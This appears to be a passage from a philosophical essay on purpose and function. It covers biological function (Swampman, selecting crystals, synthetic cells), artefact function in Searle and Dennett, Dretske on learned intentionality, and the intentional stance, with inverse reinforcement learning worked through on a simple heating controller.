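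Reproduction is another difficulty, because an animal can live without its reproductive organs. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno 2011) treats parents and offspring as parts of a single organisation that maintains itself over time. The organs then help to maintain the organisation that produced them. This solves the problem, but the self-maintaining organisation is no longer just the individual animal.

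### Machines without needs

Hans Jonas objected that a feedback machine has no needs. If the boiler breaks and the room freezes, the thermostat has failed to keep the room at 20 degrees but is not harmed, whereas a lizard in the same room may die. Sachs (2023), in *Naturalized Teleology*, takes this to be the core of Jonas's criticism of cybernetics, which could describe how an animal steers towards food but had no concept of the animal needing it.

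Jonas thought that needs come from the way organisms exist. A stone stays the same stone without doing anything, but an organism has to keep replacing its own material, so it depends on its surroundings for food even as it keeps itself distinct from them. According to Jonas, its first goal is to go on existing.

Sachs agrees that feedback is not enough to explain needs, but argues that the organisational account can explain them. An organism is *thermodynamically open*, because it runs down unless it takes in energy and matter. It is also *organisationally closed*, because structures such as blood vessels and membranes direct this flow in ways that sustain one another. The lizard needs warmth because these structures break down without it. The thermostat's metal strip and switch do not make or repair each other, so a cold room does not threaten them.

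Jonas would not have accepted this explanation. He argued that an observer who knew all of physics but had no body would see particles moving but would never recognise an organism as something that exists for its own sake. In his view, people can recognise this because they are alive and know what it is like to need things. Nahas quotes his conclusion that "there is no teleology without inwardness". If he was right, plants have purposes only if they have some kind of inner life.

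### Swampman, crystals and synthetic cells

Philosophers have tested these accounts on cases in which history, present activity and a maker's intentions come apart.

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a tree in a swamp and rearranging its particles, by chance, into an exact duplicate of a man. Swampman's heart pumps blood as well as anyone's, but he has no ancestors. Davidson was interested in whether such a creature could have thoughts, but later writers have used the example to ask whether Swampman's heart has a function.

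*Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?* (Bedau, 1991) describes a lifeless world in which a population of crystals undergoes natural selection. This could happen if crystals broke into fragments that grew into new crystals with the same pattern of flaws, and some patterns led to faster growth or easier breaking. Those patterns would become common because of their effects.

In *A Functional Naturalism*, Nguyen wanted a case that might really occur, so he drew on attempts to build living cells from non-living molecules. The researchers he discusses count a chemical system as alive if it combines a container, a metabolism and a program that stores information and controls the other two. In 2016 Steen Rasmussen's team reported systems with most of these features, but without an effective way for the DNA to copy itself. Nguyen calls the first complete cell of this kind Eve. Eve has a metaboliser,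 a part that takes in resources and uses them for growth and repair, and would die without it.

Nguyen uses a second cell to answer the objection that the metaboliser has its function only because Eve's makers intended it to do this job. Alice, an expert who has made hundreds of living cells, hits her head and comes to believe that the metaboliser stores information and that the program handles metabolism. She still remembers how to put the molecules together and makes Steve, an exact physical duplicate of Eve. She intends Steve's metaboliser to store information, but it keeps Steve alive by running the cell's metabolism.

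| Case | Selected effects | Causal role | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swampman's heart | No function | To pump, relative to circulation | To pump |
| The crystals' flaws | To help the crystals spread | To help the crystals spread, relative to their capacity to do so | No function |
| Steve's metaboliser | No function, unless Alice's earlier work counts as selection | To run metabolism, relative to Steve's capacity to stay alive | To run metabolism |

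Defenders of selected effects tend to accept that Swampman's heart has no function and dismiss the case as science fiction. But that conclusion is hard to defend, because if his heart began to quiver, a cardiologist would diagnose a malfunction and treat it, even after learning about the lightning. On the organisational account, his heart can have a function even though lightning made it, because his body starts to maintain it with the first few beats.

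The crystals are a problem for the view that selection is enough for a function. An obvious repair is to restrict functions to parts of living things. Nguyen accepts that this excludes the crystals, though he notes that Bedau later defended a theory of life on which crystals count as alive. The organisational account excludes them without a separate condition about life. Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher whom Nahas discusses, observed that a growing crystal uses up the solution it needs to grow, whereas an organism preserves its own capacity to keep developing.

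Nguyen uses Steve to argue that selection isn't necessary for a function either. He then argues that Eve's metaboliser has two functions that happen to coincide, one from its makers' intentions and the other from its part in keeping Eve alive. This step assumes that physical duplicates must have the same biological functions. Defenders of selected effects would reject that assumption because they think a function depends on history. Similarly, a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't legal tender, even though it is physically identical to a real one.

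They could also question whether Steve is free of selection. Alice keeps using her recipe because the cells she made with it earlier stayed alive, and they stayed alive because their metabolisers worked. On a broad reading of Wright's definition, Steve's metaboliser is there because of what earlier ones did. Eve had no living predecessors, but its makers chose its parts for the jobs they do. Swampman is therefore still the clearest case of function without selection, although he is the least realistic. Steve's case does show that a maker's intention for a part can differ from the part's contribution to staying alive, and that a biologist who wanted to keep Steve alive would ignore Alice's intention.

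### Bedau's value diagnosis

Bedau holds that a marble rolling in a bowl has no goal because its behaviour is of no value to anything. He tests this view by keeping the behaviour the same and adding someone who benefits from it. In one case, an animal's sense of balance depends on an organ in which something like a marble rolls in something like a bowl. The rolling is good for the animal, and it now seems to have a function. It also seems to have one when people put a marble and a bowl on a surface to check whether the surface is steady.

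In Bedau's view, the marble acquires a function because the animal and the people can benefit. A critic might say that it acquires one because it is now part of a more complex system. Bedau replies that a solar system with many planets, moons and rings could also contain a simple system that returns to equilibrium, but this would not give either of them a goal.

According to Bedau, X is good for Y when Y has interests of its own that do not depend on how anyone else values Y, and X promotes or partly constitutes those interests. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to keep going, but Bedau denies that the water is good for it, since a whirlpool cannot be better or worse off. His condition is therefore stricter than Sachs's explanation of needs, which is based on what a system requires to maintain itself.

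Nguyen proposes that a part of a living thing has the function of doing something only if doing it is, in itself, good for that living thing. This explains why thumping is not a function of the heart, since a person whose heart pumped just as well in silence would be no worse off. The activity need not be good for the living thing on balance. If a man is being tortured with no hope of escape, it may be bad for him overall that his heart keeps him alive, but pumping is still its function because being alive is one good among others. In some species that breed once and die, the adrenal glands release lethal amounts of hormone during mating. Nguyen counts this as a function too, because he includes reproduction among the things that are good for an animal.

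### Function without value

Many philosophers would prefer an account of function that does not mention value, because they think science describes facts and what is good is not a fact. Nguyen argues against them that biology describes functions, functions involve what is good for an organism, and so biology describes some values. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to define function without referring to what is good for an organism.

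Wright's definition, without natural selection, seems too broad for this purpose. Bedau describes a stick that drifts against a rock, creates a backwash because it is pinned there, and stays pinned because of the backwash. But the stick does not create the backwash in order to stay there. Nguyen adds that requiring the object to be part of a living thing does not help, since a branch still attached to a tree could be pinned in the same way.

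On the selected effects account, neither the stick nor the branch has the function of creating backwash, because natural selection did not favour either of them for doing so. The account also applies to some fruit fly genes that spread by disabling sperm that do not carry them. This does the fly no good and may reduce its fertility, but natural selection has favoured the genes for doing it, so a defender of selected effects can say that it is their function. Nguyen would have to deny that it is their function or say that things can be good for genes, which seems no more plausible than saying the same of crystals.

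John Basl and Ronald Sandler raise a different objection. They argue that if organisms without feelings have a good of their own, claims about that good are arbitrary unless something explains what it consists in. They are inclined to explain it by selection, which would make function more basic than value. Nguyen replies that we can understand function in terms of an organism's good without a theory of that good, much as people can talk about many things they cannot analyse. This reply is partly fair, but someone who doubts that plants have a good at all will still want the explanation.

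The organisational account could supply a standard for what is good for an organism. Water is good for a plant because the plant needs it to maintain itself. Talk of value may then seem unnecessary, since the plant's needs already determine the functions of its parts. Mossio and colleagues claim that a system's present organisation fixes the norms its parts should meet, and that these norms are not arbitrary. But some supporters of the account do speak of values. Saborido and Moreno, writing about health and disease, hold that life itself brings norms that "instantiate objective values". A critic can ask either group why survival should be the standard. They can answer that an organism's own activity keeps it alive, though the critic may say that this makes survival important for explaining the organism but doesn't show that survival is good.

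Philosophers could also replace the ordinary concept of function with a value-free one for scientific use. Nguyen thinks they should then admit to changing the subject, since people ordinarily believe that the heart has its function at least partly because pumping is good for the animal. A biologist may not mind the change, because selected effects explain why a trait exists and causal roles explain how it works, and neither explanation requires her to decide whether anything is good for an organism.

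### A good without liking

Having an interest in something is different from taking an interest in it, a distinction Nguyen takes from the philosopher Tom Regan. A gardener takes an interest in the rain when she looks at the forecast. Her beans have an interest in the rain because they will wither without it, though they presumably have no attitude towards it.

If that is right, a plant can have purposes without liking anything. Its roots are for taking up water, which is good for the plant whether or not anybody cares. The plant did not choose this purpose, because it never selected water over something else for a reason. This fits the argument against choosing all the way down, on which a system that likes nothing cannot choose a purpose but may have one because of the facts.

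Someone could reject Bedau's talk of value and still accept this, because roots also have functions on the selected-effects and organisational accounts. No one chose the purpose on either account, but only the organisational account clearly makes it the plant's own, because it bases the purpose on how the plant now maintains itself. The selected-effects account bases it on what happened to the plant's ancestors, so an exact duplicate without ancestors would lack it.

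The environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott would object that the plant's good comes from us. In a passage that Bedau quotes, Callicott says that observers project value onto nature through their feelings, and that if all consciousness disappeared there would be no good or evil. On this view, a plant that likes nothing has a good only because somebody else likes or cares about something. Bedau replies that he is not talking about ethical values such as justice, and that people can find out by investigation what makes a plant healthy. A gardener may love watering her cactus every day and be wrong to think that it is good for the cactus. Callicott could accept this and say that the cactus's health matters because of her feelings, but that what keeps it healthy does not depend on them. Bedau allows that if value is a projection, purposes may be too.

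A follower of Jonas would instead object that the plant does have an inner life, however slight. Another critic might define liking without reference to inner life, as any state that moves a system towards what is good for it. A bean shoot that bends towards the window would then like light. The plant would no longer be an example of purpose without liking, but liking would be so common that it would do little to explain how people choose their ends.

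A more modest critic would accept that roots have a function but deny that we can learn much from this about the purposes people care about. The function of a root is to take up water, but it does not follow that the plant is trying to get water, let alone that it pursues water as an end. Even if natural functions are plain facts, a person still has to decide whether to eat, and she can go on hunger strike without changing what her stomach is for.

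## Purposes given by a maker or user

A screwdriver is for driving screws, although it pursues nothing and is no worse off if it rusts. Its purpose has to come from people. Philosophers disagree about which people can give it a purpose and how far its physical make-up limits what that purpose can be.

### Designers and users

On a *design account*, an artefact's function is what its maker meant it to do. On a *use account*, it is what people use it to do. The two accounts usually give the same answer, but they differ if a decorator buys a screwdriver and only ever uses it to open paint tins. On the design account, she owns a screwdriver and uses it for something else, while on the use account it has become a tin opener, at least after she has made a habit of it.

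One-off uses are a problem for the use account. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions*, discusses a coin used to turn a screw. The coin does the job, but it isn't a screwdriver, and Kroes would call driving screws its *accidental* function, not its *proper* one. A defender of the use account can require a settled practice, but then has to say how many uses make a practice settled. The use account also has trouble with a new screwdriver still in its packet, because nobody has used it for anything. The design account easily handles the coin and the new screwdriver, but not a stone that a cook keeps for crushing garlic, since nobody made the stone.

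Suppose a family has used a forked iron bar to lift drain covers for three generations, and nobody knows who made it. On the design account, the bar has a function that no living person knows, and the family may have been misusing it all along. On the use account, it is for lifting drain covers. If a historian then learns from the blacksmith's ledger that he made the bar for pulling up fence posts, both sides can accept this, but they will disagree about whether she has found out what the bar is for or only what it used to be for.

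Kroes asks why a designer's intentions should count for more than a user's. He thinks it can't be an accident that they do, because the link between a tool's function and its construction would then be accidental too, which engineers would find hard to believe. One possible answer is that the designer's purpose explains the construction. A screwdriver's blade is flat and its steel is hard because someone wanted to turn slotted screws. If a decorator uses it to open paint tins, her purpose explains none of this, though it explains why she keeps the tool with her brushes. People have less to argue about once they say whose purpose they mean, but they may still disagree about faults. For example, a shop may refund a screwdriver whose tip snapped in a screw but not one whose tip snapped under a paint lid.

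The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gives makers less authority. Someone may set out to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. Dennett doesn't think there has to be a single right answer about which it is. He says that what an object does well is a better guide to how people will use it in future than what its maker said. Even if he is right, the maker's intention still matters to a customer who paid for a watch and can fairly complain that it doesn't work.

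In *On collectively assigning features to artifacts*, Gouvea calls it reasonable to think that an artefact's function helps determine what kind of thing it is. Combined with the use account, this would mean that the decorator has destroyed a screwdriver and created a tin opener without altering the metal. It seems better to say that she still has one tool, which now has a second function.

### Paperweights, clocks and money

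Anyone can make a stone a paperweight by putting it on some loose papers. Deciding that the stone is a paperweight is enough if the person also uses it a little as one, or is ready to. The decision alone doesn't seem to be enough, since deciding that a particular rock on Mars is a paperweight changes nothing about the rock or how anyone uses it.

Nobody can make the stone a clock in this way, because nothing about a stone on a desk changes regularly enough to tell the time by. If someone stands the stone upright in a sunny field and marks the ground around it, its shadow will show the hour, and the stone will be part of a sundial. So a decision can give an object this kind of function only if the object can do the job in some arrangement.

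In *The Construction of Social Reality* (Searle, 1995), the American philosopher John Searle says that a banknote has a *status function*, which it can perform only because people collectively accept that it counts as money. Kroes contrasts this with the *causal* function of a screwdriver, which depends on its shape and material. Villagers could agree to use stones as money, although nothing in the stones makes them suitable for buying bread. One villager could not turn a stone into money alone, but she could use it as a paperweight without anyone else's agreement.

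The physical limit is not strict, because a stopped clock is still a clock even though it cannot tell the time. A stone cannot tell the time either, but it is not a clock, presumably because nobody built it for that purpose. Kroes describes a screwdriver that wears down until it is a bad screwdriver and finally not a screwdriver at all. He doubts that a purely physical test could find the point at which it stops being one. The worn tool can still function as a screwdriver if it does the job well enough, and what counts as well enough depends on what people want from it.

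### Are all functions assigned?

Searle extends this account to every function, including the heart's. He divides the world's features into *intrinsic* and *observer-relative* ones. A screwdriver's mass is intrinsic, because it would be the same whatever anyone thought. Being a screwdriver is observer-relative, because it depends on people having made, used or regarded the object as one. The attitudes themselves are intrinsic features of the people who hold them. Someone who takes a screwdriver for a chisel is still wrong on this view, because there are facts about how people made it and use it.

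*Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* objects that calling a screwdriver observer-relative in this sense seems "either false or trivial". Designers deliberately shape the tool and users intend its effect on the screw, but these are facts about what people did and meant, not about how an onlooker regards the result. Searle can answer that his "observers" include makers and users. The claim about screwdrivers is then true but unsurprising, and the claim about hearts is the interesting one.

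According to Searle, it is an intrinsic fact that the heart pumps blood and so helps the animal survive. When biologists add that pumping is the heart's *function*, they rely on the value people place on survival. If people valued glorifying God with thumping noises above all else, the heart's function would be to thump, and a louder heart would be a better one. Searle accepts that discoveries like William Harvey's are real, but says that people discover causes and then add a purpose to them.

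He also rejects attempts to define a trait's function by its history. Like the critics who cite Harvey, he thinks the heart's function doesn't depend on any theory of evolution. He adds that colds exist because they spread germs, but nobody thinks that is their function. A defender of selected effects could reply that sneezing may have a function for the virus, much as an oak gall has one for the wasp.

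Searle's claim that the relevant values must be ours is the weaker part of his view. A vet who hated dogs and wanted a particular dog dead would still diagnose its failing kidney as faulty. Searle could say that she is applying a standard other people hold. But philosophers who base function on self-maintenance or on what is good for the organism can explain the diagnosis more simply by saying that the dog needs its kidney. In *Deontic Intentionality*, Gabor (2024) also defends a naturalistic account on which purposes in organisms and societies are real, and argues that critics have too narrow an idea of what facts could make them real.

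### Intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality

Searle's view of purposes rests on his theory of *intentionality*, the philosophers' term for the way that thoughts, words and pictures are about things. Intending to do something is only one example of it. He distinguishes three cases, which a shopping trip can illustrate:

- A man who wants milk has *intrinsic* intentionality. His desire is about milk, whatever anyone else makes of it.
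- The word "milk" on his shopping list has *derived* intentionality. The ink is about milk only because people use those marks to mean it.
- A lawn that "wants" rain has only *as-if* intentionality. People talk as if it had a desire, but it has none.

Derived intentionality is real, unlike as-if intentionality, which is a figure of speech. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle grounds the meaning of language in the more basic intentionality of the mind and brain.

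Searle (1997), in *The Explanation of Cognition*, gives a reason for not counting everything that behaves predictably as following a rule. A falling stone covers a distance proportional to the square of the time, but it doesn't calculate the distance. The formula only *describes* its fall. When Searle drives in England, the rule "drive on the left" *guides* him, because the content of the rule is among the causes of what he does. In a British car, his driving would have looked the same if he had instead followed the rule "keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line". He also requires that a person could in principle become conscious of a rule that guides them. Many of his critics would accept the distinction between guiding and describing but not this requirement.

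### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett attacked the idea of intrinsic intentionality in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987). He begins with the coin tester in an American soft-drink machine. When someone puts in a quarter, the tester goes into a physical state he calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some worthless metal slugs also put it into Q. Physics explains both results equally well. Accepting a slug counts as a mistake only because the machine's designers, owners and users want it to accept quarters. Searle could agree, and would say that Q has derived intentionality.

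Dennett then imagines someone sending the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as American quarters, so ordinary vending machines could not distinguish them. In Panama, a quarter-balboa puts the tester into the same state as before, but accepting it is now correct, and accepting an American quarter is a mistake. The tester's purpose has changed without any change inside it. Dennett thinks that even a counter showing 1,435,792 coins from its years in America would not establish what it is for now.

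On his account, the tester's function depends on why it is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise picked it because it would accept quarter-balboas, detecting them is its function from the first coin. If it came to Panama by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, and it acquires the new function only when somebody notices that it is useful and starts using it for that. This is a use account that also requires someone to adopt the device because of what it can do. The decorator's screwdriver would meet this condition if she chose it because it was good at lifting lids.

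Few people would object to treating a coin tester like this, but Dennett applies the same rules to human beings. He imagines moving a man called Jones to a planet with "schmorses", animals that only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell from horses. Jones looks out of the window and sees one. Searle and others hold that he must either wrongly think it is a horse or rightly think it is a schmorse, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett says that if Jones's history and situation support both interpretations, there is no further fact about which is correct.

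A similar doubt could arise about ends. A student nurse may say that she wants to relieve pain, and there may be no fact about whether she wants the pain to stop or wants to be the person who stops it. Her end would then be vague, but it would still be hers. Cases with two equally good interpretations may also be rare. *On the nature of purpose* (Nora_Ammann, 2021) reports a later argument in which Dennett compares such cases to a crossword with two complete solutions, which is hard to make even deliberately.

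### The robot and the genes

Dennett's other main example is a robot. Suppose you want to see the year 2401, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule that needs energy and protection for more than four hundred years. A fixed installation might be in the path of a new motorway, so you build a giant robot to carry the capsule. It has to find fuel, avoid danger and bargain with other people's robots. Since you will be unconscious, it also has to make its own plans, some of which may last a century. It will need to monitor its inner states and be able to report on them. Another robot may even persuade it to abandon you and its mission.

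Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot's plans and decisions are derived from yours. Dennett replies that human beings are in the same position. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes, which can't act quickly or intelligently for themselves. Applied to purposes, the argument runs as follows:

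1. If a thing exists because it serves the ends of something else, all its purposes derive from those ends.
2. The robot exists because it serves its owner's ends.
3. Human beings exist because their bodies serve the ends of their genes.
4. So the robot's purposes derive from its owner's ends, and human purposes derive from the ends of genes.

Dennett accepts this conclusion and thinks it does people no harm. Others may be so sure their purposes are their own that they reject Premise 1 instead. But then they would lose their reason for saying that the robot's purposes must be derived because somebody built it.

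Searle would reject Premise 1, at least for human beings. He accepts that brains evolved, but in his view a desire is intrinsic because it is a state of a conscious mind, or a state that could become conscious, and its origin makes no difference. He can also deny that the robot has purposes of its own by saying that it isn't conscious, without mentioning who built it. This position is consistent, but the disagreement is then about consciousness, and how the robot was built no longer supports either side. Searle needs a reason to think that a machine which monitors and discusses its own states is not conscious. His well-known argument that running a program is never enough for understanding offers one, but that argument is as controversial as the conclusion it would support here.

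Another reason to doubt Premise 1 is that it treats two kinds of dependence as the same. The marks on a shopping list depend on people for their meaning all the time, and would be about nothing if everyone who could read them died. But if the robot's owner died in his capsule in 2150, the robot would go on looking for fuel and avoiding cliffs. It depended on him for its existence but doesn't depend on him for what it is doing now.

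Premise 2 is true because Dennett stipulates it, but it covers less than it seems to. The owner wanted the robot to protect him. If it wades into the sea to help another robot, it is not serving any end of his. He gave it the ability to form such plans, as parents give a child the ability to speak, but he did not give it this plan.

Dennett himself sees the difficulty with Premise 3. He says that genes "could not be more stupid" and have no ends in the ordinary sense. He therefore traces human purposes to natural selection. He thinks that selection responds to reasons without representing them, because it favours a trait for some of its effects and not others. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, he makes the same point by quoting one of Darwin's early critics, who complained that on this theory a perfect machine can be made without anyone knowing how to make it.

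Searle thinks the argument fails here, because Darwin removed purpose from the origin of species, and human purposes can't derive from purposes that natural selection doesn't have. Dennett answers that anyone who says eyes are for seeing already accepts that selection favours things for reasons. That works against a biologist who believes in natural functions, but Searle thinks people assign those functions too. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg goes further. In an exchange of letters that Nora_Ammann summarises, he argues that natural selection explains purposes away, including human ones. As Ammann reads him, Dennett replies that the purposes people represent have effects, since a parent who tells a child to eat an apple a day changes what the child does.

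The comparison with the robot can still hold without Premise 3. Even if natural selection has no ends, human beings owe their basic drives to a process they did not control. But this weaker claim is only about where the drives came from, so it doesn't imply that they belong to anything other than the people who have them.

### Dretske on learning

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought a machine could acquire intentionality that no designer had given it, but only by learning. His account starts from what one event reliably indicates about another. When a doorbell is working, its ring indicates that someone is pressing the button. If a short circuit sets it off, the ring no longer indicates this but is still *supposed* to, which makes it a false alarm. The people who installed the doorbell gave it this function, and Dretske wanted to find cases where the function comes from the system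 itself.

The robot can illustrate his proposal. Suppose the ground trembles slightly before a landslide, and the trembling puts one of the robot's sensors into a state, T, which at first has no effect. After several landslides, the robot's learning mechanism connects T to its legs, so that it retreats whenever T occurs. T controls the retreat because it has indicated landslides in the past, so indicating them is now its job. No engineer gave it this job, or even needed to know about the trembling. If a passing lorry shakes the ground and the robot retreats, T has given a false alarm.

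Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could come to have original intentionality in this way but could not have it when it was created. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the account needs a sharp line between learning and using what one has learned, and he questioned whether anything marks the end of learning. If the lorry passes early on, it isn't clear whether T is in error or is still acquiring the job of indicating landslides *or* lorries. Fodor also pointed out that unlearned states would have no such jobs. Dennett's example is a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. Dretske accepted this consequence and denied that there are innate beliefs.

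Dennett adds that natural selection is also a process of trial and error, so if learning can give a state its job during an animal's life, selection should be able to do so over the history of a species. This is a good objection to the idea that only learning can give a state its job, but it doesn't count against Dretske's positive claim, because T would still have a job that nobody assigned.

A more important limit is that the robot has only learned a new means to the end its engineers gave it. It retreats because they built it to strengthen whatever connections keep the capsule safe, much as engineers in machine learning decide what training should reinforce. Dretske's account can explain how T came to be for detecting landslides without anyone deciding that it should be, but not how the robot could acquire an end other than keeping the capsule safe.

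### Where a purpose came from and whose it is

Calling a purpose "derived" can mean that it came from outside the system, or that it isn't the system's own. These claims are different, because a child raised to a trade gets that purpose from others but can still make it their own.

A purpose that someone is given by others can become their own. Suppose a couple who own a boatyard decide before their son can walk that he will build boats. They give him a small mallet when he is six and an apprenticeship when he is sixteen, and never mention any other work. At thirty he is a boatbuilder. If he does the work only because his parents are watching, and stops when they sell the yard, then building boats was their purpose for him, and he went along with it for some purpose of his own, such as keeping the peace. But if he rents a shed after the sale, turns down better-paid work, and argues with his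 father about how to build a hull, then building boats has become his own purpose, even though it came from his parents.

One can tell these cases apart by asking what would happen if the people who gave the purpose withdrew it. If the owner of the vending machine decides to use it as a doorstop, its purpose changes at once, although nothing inside it changes. If the boatbuilder's parents decide that he should have been a dentist, he goes on building boats unless something changes in him. The robot is like the boatbuilder. Even if its sleeping owner could abandon the project, the robot would keep guarding him until somebody rewired it.

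The thermostat also passes this test. If the householder decides she would prefer 18 degrees but forgets to turn the dial, it will keep the room at 20. A commenter on Nora_Ammann's essay similarly says that the thermostat's purpose was its designer's, but is physically present in the device once someone has installed it. So the test can show that a goal no longer depends on anyone's present intentions, but not that the system pursues it as an end. Unlike the thermostat, the boatbuilder also notices and minds when a hull is badly made, and he could give up the trade if he came to think it pointless.

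The son's parents may have shaped what he enjoys as well as what he does, but that alone doesn't stop his devotion to boats from being his own, though an implanted liking raises other problems. If any outside cause were enough to stop a purpose from being someone's own, nobody would have a purpose of their own, since no one creates their own starting point. The word "own" would then no longer distinguish the man who rents the shed from the man who stops when his parents sell the yard. An inside origin isn't enough to make a purpose someone's own either, since a tumour grows from a woman's own cells but its growth isn't one of her purposes.

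Dennett similarly writes that people's interests can diverge from those of their genes, and that people can learn to ignore what their genes "built" them for and work out their own idea of the highest good. For example, a couple can decide not to have children, even though the capacity to plan that they use to avoid it exists because it helped their ancestors reproduce.

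## Goals ascribed by an observer

An observer can ascribe a goal to a system without knowing who made it or whether anything is good for it. A spectator who says a chess program wants the queen is trying to predict its next move, and she may predict it correctly without knowing what the program is for. It is less clear whether she has discovered something about the program or only chosen a way of describing it.

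### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three stances an observer can take towards a system. From the *physical stance*, she predicts what it will do from its material and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, she assumes it will work as its designers intended. From the *intentional stance*, she treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts it will act accordingly.

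According to Dennett, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) explains, an observer is justified in ascribing goals to a system when this is useful for predicting its behaviour. For example, a spectator who knows the position and assumes that a chess program wants to win can predict in a second that it will take an undefended queen. Nobody could calculate the program's voltages in time to predict the move, and reading its code would take days. This way of predicting behaviour, called the intentional stance, also works for a thermostat, but it adds little there because anyone who knows how the metal strip works can predict just as much.

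The spectator can choose her stance, but not how well her predictions turn out. If she assumes that the program wants to lose, she will mispredict most of its moves. This suggests that an observer can find a system's goal by trying several and keeping the one that predicts best. However, many different goals can fit the same behaviour.

### A heating controller

Suppose a room is either cold or warm, and at each step a controller either heats or idles. Heating makes the room warm at the next step, and idling leaves the temperature unchanged. An observer sees that the controller always heats when the room is cold and idles when it is warm. She guesses that the controller's goal is to keep the room warm without wasting fuel.

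To make the guess precise, she writes down a *reward*, a number for how good each step is. A warm step is worth 1, a cold step 0, and heating subtracts 0.1. She uses a discount of 0.9, so each step counts nine-tenths as much as the one before. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted total reward, whether the room starts cold or warm.

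Under the controller's policy, a warm room stays warm, so the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ⋯ = 10. If the room starts cold, heating it gives a reward of −0.1 and the room is warm from the next step, so the total is −0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.9. The observer can check whether the policy is optimal by calculating the total if the controller took each action once and then returned to the policy.

| Room | Heat | Idle |
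|---|---|---|
| Cold | −0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 8.9 = 8.01 |
| Warm | 1 − 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |

The controller takes the better action in both rows. In such problems, a policy is optimal if no single change can improve it, so the observer's guess fits the controller's behavior.

Other guesses fit too. The policy would still be optimal if the penalty for heating were 5, or any other value between 0 and 9, because the warmth that follows is worth 9. It is also optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, because all four possible policies (heating or idling in each kind of room) then have a total of zero. The observer could also reverse her reward, so that warmth is worth −1 and heating is worth 0.1, and suppose that the controller is a perfect minimiser. The controller would then behave in the same way, with totals of −10 and −8.9, the lowest possible.

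*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of working out a reward from behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) credits Stuart Russell in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000, with the observation that a reward of zero is consistent with anything a system does. But a reward of zero is a poor explanation of the controller, because it fits all four policies equally well and gives no reason to expect the one the controller follows.

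The observer can narrow down the penalty for heating by changing the room. For example, she could open a window, so that a warm room turns cold at the next step unless the controller heats it. Each step of heating then produces only one warm step, worth 0.9. A controller that adapts to the new conditions will heat at every step if the penalty is 0.1, and never if it is 5. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that watching an optimal agent in enough different environments removes this kind of ambiguity. But it doesn't rule out the reversed reward, because a perfect minimiser of that reward would adapt in the same way.

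For the controller, maximising a reward and minimising its opposite seem to be a single goal described in two ways, just as a firm can maximise profits or minimise losses. The choice of description matters more if someone plans to act on it. Suppose a robot assistant watches a householder to learn her reward and then tries to maximise it for her. If it concludes that she hates warmth but is perfectly bad at avoiding it, it will turn her heating off.

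### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann generalise the problem by treating behaviour as the product of a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions. A planner might maximise the reward perfectly or minimise it perfectly, and a human planner includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, so she cannot tell from it whether someone who lost at chess wanted to win and played badly or wanted to lose and played well. For any reward she proposes, some planner would produce the behaviour she saw, even if it is one that ignores rewards altogether.

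An obvious response is to prefer the simplest combination. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and argue that this favours absurd explanations. For the heating controller, these would include:

- a reward of zero, with a planner that heats cold rooms and idles in warm ones whatever the reward is;
- a reward of 1 for heating a cold room or idling in a warm one and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
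- the negative of that second reward, with a planner that takes the action with the lowest.

Describing any of these combinations of planner and reward takes little more information than describing the behaviour. No combination that fits the behaviour can be much simpler, because each one must contain enough information to reproduce it. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols to a program, so a sensible explanation and its reverse are about equally simple.

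The explanation of human behaviour that people would accept is probably much longer. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation has to account for the size of this effect and for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to specify which choices are mistakes, which people disagree about. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The length of an explanation also depends on the programming language it is written in, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

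Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that she can't get these from behaviour alone. People often agree about what somebody wants, so they must share some of these assumptions. The observer still needs them when she asks people what they want, because the answers are more behaviour to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes.

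An observer cannot tell what an animal wants from knowledge of evolution alone, because natural selection acts on what animals do. An animal that wanted to starve and always failed would eat as well as one that wanted food and always succeeded, so selection would favour both equally. To rule out the desire to starve, the observer needs either an assumption about how wanting usually leads to action or some knowledge of the animal's brain.

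### A goal for every system

McGregor and his co-authors consider any system that receives inputs and produces outputs in steps, perhaps partly at random. In their framework, an observer ascribes a goal and beliefs together by imagining an environment that responds to the system's outputs and sometimes registers a success. The ascription is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of at least one success in that environment. The imagined environment stands for what the system "believes", so it can differ greatly from the real one.

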